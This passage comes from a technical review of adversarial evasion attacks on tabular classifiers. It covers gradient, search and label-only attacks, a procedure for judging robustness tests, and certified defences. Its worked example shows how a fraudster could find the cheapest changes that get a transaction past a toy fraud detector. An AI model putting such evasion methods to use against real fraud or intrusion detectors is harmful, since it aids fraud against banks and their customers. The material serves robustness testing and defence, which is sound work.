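CaFA also treats numeric and categorical features separately at first. TabPGD limits how far each numeric feature can move but does not limit category changes. A second stage then reduces the number of features changed. It calculates each feature's importance as its gradient times its change, divided by its range, and sums the values across a one-hot group's columns so that the group counts as one feature. It freezes the least important feature, runs TabPGD again and repeats this up to 30 times.

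If prices are available, the tester can set a single budget for changes across all features. When there are few combinations of categories, the tester can find the cheapest numeric change for each one. The fraud detector has twelve combinations of device and email, six of which appear here.

| Device and email | Score with two purchases | Extra purchases needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| android, free | 1.70 | 12 | $36 |
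| android, paid | 0.60 | 5 | $20 |
| iphone, free | 0.30 | 3 | $12 |
| desktop, free | 0.20 | 2 | $8 |
| desktop, paid | −0.90 | 0 | $7 |
| other, paid | −0.10 | 0 | $6 |

The iPhone needs three extra purchases because two bring the score to exactly zero, which the detector still flags. For a neural network, the tester would replace the division with a numeric attack that can use any budget left over from the category changes. If there are too many combinations to list, a greedy search can produce a shortlist.

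If changes have no prices, a tester can instead weight the one-hot columns in the distance. With a weight of w, a change of category has an L2 length of w√2, so w = 0.21 makes it about as long as moving a numeric feature across 30% of its range. However, L2 lengths don't add up the way prices do. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, a category change of length 0.3 leaves √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 for the numeric features, so the attacker has used 60% of the budget and still has 80% of it left. An L1 budget would leave 0.2, which is easier to interpret as a price.

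### Type handling in CAPGD and the Constrained Adaptive Attack

CAPGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size and penalises records that break rules between features. The Constrained Adaptive Attack runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA, a genetic search, on the records for which CAPGD failed. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) classifies both as supporting continuous, discrete and categorical features, but does not fully explain how they do so.

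After each step, CAPGD applies a repair operator. The 2024 paper defines this operator only for features that an equation determines, such as a total, which the operator recomputes from the other features. The paper gives no rule for rounding integers or for returning a one-hot group to a single category. The documentation of TabularBench, the software library that contains the attacks, likewise lists options for repairing equations after every step and at the end, but none for rounding.

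In the 2023 version of the work, Simonetto and colleagues round integers towards their original values after every step, but describe no repair for one-hot groups. The rounding undoes any step shorter than one whole unit. CAPGD partly avoids this problem by starting with a step twice as long as the budget, but it halves the step when progress stalls, so later steps are more likely to be undone.

The final check in the 2024 paper requires each record to satisfy all the constraints, including feature types, and to stay within the budget. The evaluation counts invalid records as correctly classified. A strict check would reject nearly all of CAPGD's unrounded outputs, because a gradient step changes every column with a non-zero gradient. Yet CAPGD lowered one network's accuracy on phishing addresses from 93.6% to 10.9%, in a dataset where many columns count special characters. The code probably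 rounds in a way the paper doesn't describe or accepts some fractional values. A tester can find out by decoding a few of the attack's outputs and encoding them again.

Simonetto and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 in their main experiments because they consider the L2 norm suitable for both numeric and categorical features. But if one-hot columns run from 0 to 1, a valid change of category has an L2 length of 1.41, which exceeds that budget. Of the four budgets they tried, from 0.25 to 5, only the largest would allow such a change. Unless the code scales the one-hot columns down, the main results describe an attacker who can change numbers but not categories.

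## Choosing an attack and judging a robustness test

Every attack described so far misses some evasions. Gradient attacks lose some successful examples when they round them to valid feature values, and greedy search overlooks changes that work only in combination. A tester therefore needs more than one attack, and a way to check whether the attacks were strong enough for their failures to be evidence of robustness.

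### A testing procedure

1. List the features the attacker can change, the values each can take and, if possible, the price of each change. Then set the budget. Do this before running any attack, because afterwards it is tempting to rule out whatever worked.
2. Draw a sample of records that an attacker would want to change and that the classifier gets right. For a fraud detector, these are fraudulent transactions that it flags.
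3. Run at least one gradient attack and one search that scores actual records. If the model has no gradients, train a neural network to imitate it, attack that network, and try the results on the real model.
4. Decode, re-encode and rescore every output, and check its cost.
5. For each record, keep the cheapest valid evasion that any of the attacks found.
6. Compare the attacks with an exhaustive search at a small budget.
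7. Look for signs of a weak attack. If there are any, strengthen the attack and repeat the test.

Step 2 affects the reported success rate. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 records right and an attack fools it on 40 of those. The success rate is 50%, but a tester who attacks all 100 records and counts every wrong answer will report 60%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when every attack starts from a correctly classified record.

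### Which attack suits which case

The choice depends mainly on the type of model, the number of values per feature and the number of queries the tester can afford.

| Case | First choice | Second attack or check |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough affordable records to list | Score them all | None needed |
| Linear model | Uniform-cost search or dynamic programming | Relaxed optimum as a lower bound on cost |
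| Tree ensemble, full access | Integer program or another exact solver | Greedy search by effect per dollar |
| Neural network, few values per feature | Greedy search, plus all pairs among the top features | Cat-PGD with careful rounding |
| Neural network, hundreds of values per feature | Gradient shortlist with exact scores, or FEAT | PCAA |
| Neural network, numbers and categories | Category search alternating with numeric PGD | M-Attack or a genetic search |
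| Scores only | Greedy or beam search | Attacks transferred from a substitute model |
| Labels only | Start from an accepted record and undo changes | Attacks transferred from a substitute model |

With 20 features of ten values each and a limit of 1,000 queries per record, greedy search can make five changes, but trying every pair of changes would exceed that limit. If each feature has over a thousand values, 1,000 queries aren't enough for even one round of greedy search.

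Networks trained to generate adversarial records are a poor first choice of attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one study that compared several of these generators directly, and most of the generators did worse than the best gradient and search attacks.

### Keeping the best result for each record

If one attack succeeds on 60% of records and another on 50%, at least one of them succeeds on between 60% and 100% of records. Finding the exact figure requires comparing the results record by record. The average of the two rates, 55%, is too low, because the first attack alone succeeds on 60%.

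Silva and colleagues show how much averaging can hide. They tested a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two categorical features (protocol and connection state) and two numeric ones. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search along the decision boundary using only the model's labels. ZOO estimates gradients from small changes to the inputs. A2PM, designed for tabular data, swaps in combinations of categories found in the data. The table gives the share of 1,000 records whose prediction changed, before and after a repair step that rounds integer features and keeps only the largest entry of each one-hot group.

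| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | no repair needed | 89.2% |

Their tool, AURORA, turns such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scores 65 when the four attacks are averaged, which the tool labels "robust", but only 13, or "not robust", when the score is based on the strongest attack for each goal. ZOO's success rates are all zero, probably because small changes rarely move a record across a tree's split. Leaving ZOO out would lower the average score by more than ten points, so a tester can raise that score by including attacks that fail.

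Discounting invalid outputs instead of repairing them causes a similar problem. AURORA reduces HopSkipJump's 81.8% to 0.12% because the unrepaired records are far from real ones. With only the three unrepaired attacks, the model's average score rises to 83. Silva and colleagues give this as an example of how a tester can misjudge a model.

Their results also suggest a quick check for step 4. Across 1,000 records, the counts for a categorical feature's values should add up to 1,000. For the connection state in HopSkipJump's unrepaired output, they add up to more than 8,000.

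### Checking against exhaustive search

If an attack may change only one or two features, a tester can find exactly what it misses by trying every possible change. With 20 features of ten values each, this takes about 1.6 million queries for 100 records, which is practical for most models that a tester can run locally.

Suppose the exhaustive search finds evasions for 40 of the 100 records and the attack finds them for 30. The attack misses a quarter of the vulnerable records at two changes, and it may well miss more at five, where there are far more combinations. If the attack succeeds on more records than the exhaustive search, the test contains a mistake, such as an invalid encoding, a faulty budget check or two different definitions of success.

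When changes have prices, the tester instead lists every record within the budget. In the fraud detector, a $6 budget allows 11 records, including the original, and only one of them evades detection. A greedy search that buys the desktop first can miss that record.

Agreement at small budgets is reassuring but doesn't settle what happens at larger ones, where more changes may have to work together.

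### Tests of TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables. Each classifies a record using a set of labelled examples supplied with it, without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with CAPGD and with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which runs a genetic search wherever CAPGD fails. The table gives accuracy on the positive class in per cent.

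| Dataset | Model | Unchanged records | CAPGD | CAPGD, then genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Phishing addresses | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

A tester who ran only the gradient attack on the phishing data would think TabICL fairly robust, at 82.9%, but the genetic search lowers that figure to 20.2%.

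Testing with only one attack can also make a defence look much better than it is. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the example records with attacked versions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When they used CAPGD to attack the examples for TabPFNv2 on the phishing data, accuracy under CAPGD rose from 47.6% to 94.7%, but accuracy under the combined attack rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%. When they used the combined attack on the examples instead, accuracy under that attack rose to 69.4%.

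These results may not cover any changes of category. The main budget was 0.5 and the largest was 1.0. If Djilani and colleagues measured distance as Simonetto and colleagues did in earlier work, changing a one-hot category has length 1.41, which exceeds both budgets.

The 2026 evidence has the same gap. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, but kept only numeric features. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* used 16 mixed-type datasets and included boosted trees that handle categories directly, but the largest drops in accuracy, 14 points for XGBoost and 11 for LightGBM, came from a transformation of the numeric features.

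### Signs of a weak attack

A larger budget should usually produce more successful attacks. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference except on the intensive care data. This could mean that the remaining records are safe or that the search stopped too early. It stopped too early on the phishing data, where raising the number of genetic search steps from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both models. The phishing figures in the table come from 100 steps, so they overstate robustness.

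With discrete features, some plateaus are genuine, because a slightly larger budget may allow no new changes. A tester with a cost matrix can check whether the larger budget allows any new records.

The number of steps needs the same scrutiny. If the success rate is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If the rate stays low however many steps the attack takes, the attack may be stuck, for example because the gradient is zero or rounding undoes every step.

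A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is too weak, as when graph search beat PGD on TabNet. It is also a sign of a weak attack when records made to fool another model work better than attacking the model directly. On the loan data, a direct attack left a random forest with 27.5% accuracy, which made it look three times as robust as TabPFNv2, at 9.0%. But records that Djilani and colleagues had made to fool VIME, a neural network for tables, left the forest with only 6.5%, so its apparent advantage came from a weak attack.

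Silva and colleagues noticed another contradiction of this kind. Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of predictions when any wrong class counted as a success, but 10.9% when it had to produce one particular class. Reaching any wrong class is easier, so the attack must have missed some evasions.

A large drop in an attack's success rate after rounding is also a warning sign. Boundary Attack's rate fell from 68.8% to 9.4% after repair, yet A2PM changed 89.2% of the same model's predictions. The 9.4% rate reflects a search among impossible records, so it is weak evidence that the model is robust.

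Finally, an attack should beat random changes. Nassiri and colleagues compared theirs with random noise of the same maximum size. On one intrusion dataset, the attack on TabICL beat noise by 35 points at the smallest budget but by less than one point at the largest, where almost any disturbance changed the prediction. For categorical features, the equivalent control is a random choice among the records within the budget, with as many tries as the attack has queries. In the fraud detector, eight of the 23 changed records within a $10 budget evade detection. One random try succeeds 35% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds about 99% of the time, so needing ten queries to evade this detector is no evidence that an attack is better than random choice.

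### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker who learns only whether the detector flagged a transaction can start from a record that passes and work back towards the original. Suppose the fraudster knows that a desktop with a work address and five purchases gets through. The search could go as follows:

| Query | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | desktop, work, 5 purchases | passes |
| 2 | desktop, work, 2 purchases | passes |
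| 3 | desktop, free, 2 purchases | flagged |
| 4 | desktop, paid, 2 purchases | passes |
| 5 | android, paid, 2 purchases | flagged |
| 6 | other, paid, 2 purchases | passes |

The last record costs $6, the minimum. The attacker was lucky in the order of the queries, but never needed a score.

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, automate a search of this kind. Their attack makes larger and larger random changes until the label changes, narrows the gap between the last failure and the first success, and then moves features back towards their original values. It chooses which features to change using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It also orders each feature's categories by absolute SHAP value, so that it can take small or large steps between them.

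This ordering ignores the sign, so a category that raises the score by 0.5 ranks the same as one that lowers it by 0.5, although only one of them helps the attacker. The attacker also needs SHAP values, and estimating them from labels alone takes many queries. The results are reported in iterations rather than queries.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100% on five datasets, against models including XGBoost, CatBoost and TabPFN. Their results table omits how much the attack changed each record, which makes the high success rates hard to interpret. In two of the datasets, which describe tic-tac-toe boards and a balance scale, the inputs completely determine the correct answer. If an attack changes enough squares to turn a lost board into a won one, the classifier should change its answer. On the forest cover and credit approval data, the attack averaged exactly ten iterations,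 the maximum allowed, against nearly every model, so those runs may have stopped too early.

### What certificates add

A failed attack proves nothing about the attacks that the tester didn't try. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. A certificate supplies a lower limit by proving that no change of a given size alters the answer. Exact search can do this for some models. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, developed a method that works with any classifier, by changing categories at random:

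1. Make many copies of the record. In each copy, every feature keeps its value with probability α and otherwise switches to one of its other values, all equally likely.
2. Classify the copies and return the most common answer. This vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.
3. Work out from the size of the majority how many changed features it can withstand.

Suppose every feature has four values and α is 0.7, so each alternative value has a probability of 0.1. If an attacker switches the device from Android to desktop, the share of copies with a desktop rises from 10% to 70%, and the distribution of the other features stays the same. In the worst case, every wrong vote before the switch came from a copy with a desktop, and those copies are now seven times as common. A wrong share of q can therefore grow to at most 7q. The majority vote stays right if 7q is below one half,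 which requires at least 92.9% of the original votes to be right.

When the attacker changes two features, the share of copies with both of the attacker's values rises from 1% to 49%, so about 98.9% of the votes must then be correct.

A record without a certificate may still be safe. Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with exhaustive search on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The certificates guaranteed 92.1% accuracy against any one-pixel change, while exhaustive search showed that the true accuracy was 95.4%. With two changed pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%.

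The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a bank would have to replace its original detector with the vote to benefit from it. The vote may be less accurate because every copy contains random changes. For neural networks, the guarantee is also statistical. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 copies per record to reach 99.9% confidence.

Flipping every flag with the same probability works badly on long lists that are mostly 0. If a program has 20 of 5,000 possible flags, a flip probability of 1% adds about 50 flags it doesn't have. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) solves this by using separate probabilities for adding and removing flags. It also certifies additions and removals separately, which suits an attacker who can only add. One-hot features need the paper's version for categories, because flipping columns independently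 would create copies with two devices or none. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of features or categories.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, extended certificates to tables that mix numeric and categorical features. Their models add up single-split trees, so each feature affects the output separately. This lets them compute the vote exactly for numeric features, without sampling. For categorical features, they add up the largest harmful effects. The same reasoning applies to the fraud detector. Changing the device can lower its score of 1.7 by at most 1.5, and changing the email can lower it by at most 1.4. Changing only one of them can't evade the detector, but changing both might. The guarantee holds with certainty, but only for models in which features don't interact.

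All three methods count changed categories without weighting them by price. A tester can convert the count into a budget by adding up the cheapest changes. An attacker would have to spend at least $1 + $5 + $3 = $9 to change all three of the fraud detector's features, so a certificate for any two changed features would cover every budget below $9.

### Why published success rates can't be ranked

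Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 96.6% for PCAA on the intrusion data with five changes. The FEAT paper reports 92% for the same data and budget. The two teams attacked different classifiers with different test records, so these figures don't show that PCAA is the stronger attack.

Such differences can matter a lot. The greedy search baseline reached 91.2% in the first study, while a more thorough version reached only 80% in the second. That gap is more than twice the gap between PCAA and FEAT.

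Papers also define success differently. Silva and colleagues count every changed prediction, Djilani and colleagues measure accuracy on the positive class only, and Kazoom and colleagues report how often the attack reached a chosen class. To rank two attacks, a tester has to run both on the same model and records, with the same budget, query limit and validity check.

### What a report should state

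Published studies often leave out what readers need to repeat or compare them. Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks in their review. Of the 53 studies, 38 enforced valid types and encodings, 33 protected features that the attacker can't change and 28 preserved relations between features, but only 13 did all three. All 53 measured success, though only one did so by the money a bank would lose. Efficiency was considered in 18 studies, and 19 tested a defence.

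A report on a robustness test should state:

- which features the attacker can change, to which values and at what prices, and where the prices come from,
- how the model encodes each categorical feature,
- how many records the tester attacked, how they were chosen and whether the model had classified them correctly,
- each attack's settings, running time and number of queries, including those spent on gradients or feature rankings,
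- the success rate at several budgets after re-encoding, for each attack and for the best result per record,
- how many outputs failed the re-encoding check,
- how often the successful attacks changed categories and how often they changed numbers,
- the results of the exhaustive check and the random control,
- any certified lower limit, and which classifier it covers.

The number of records matters because a 40% success rate on 100 records has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.
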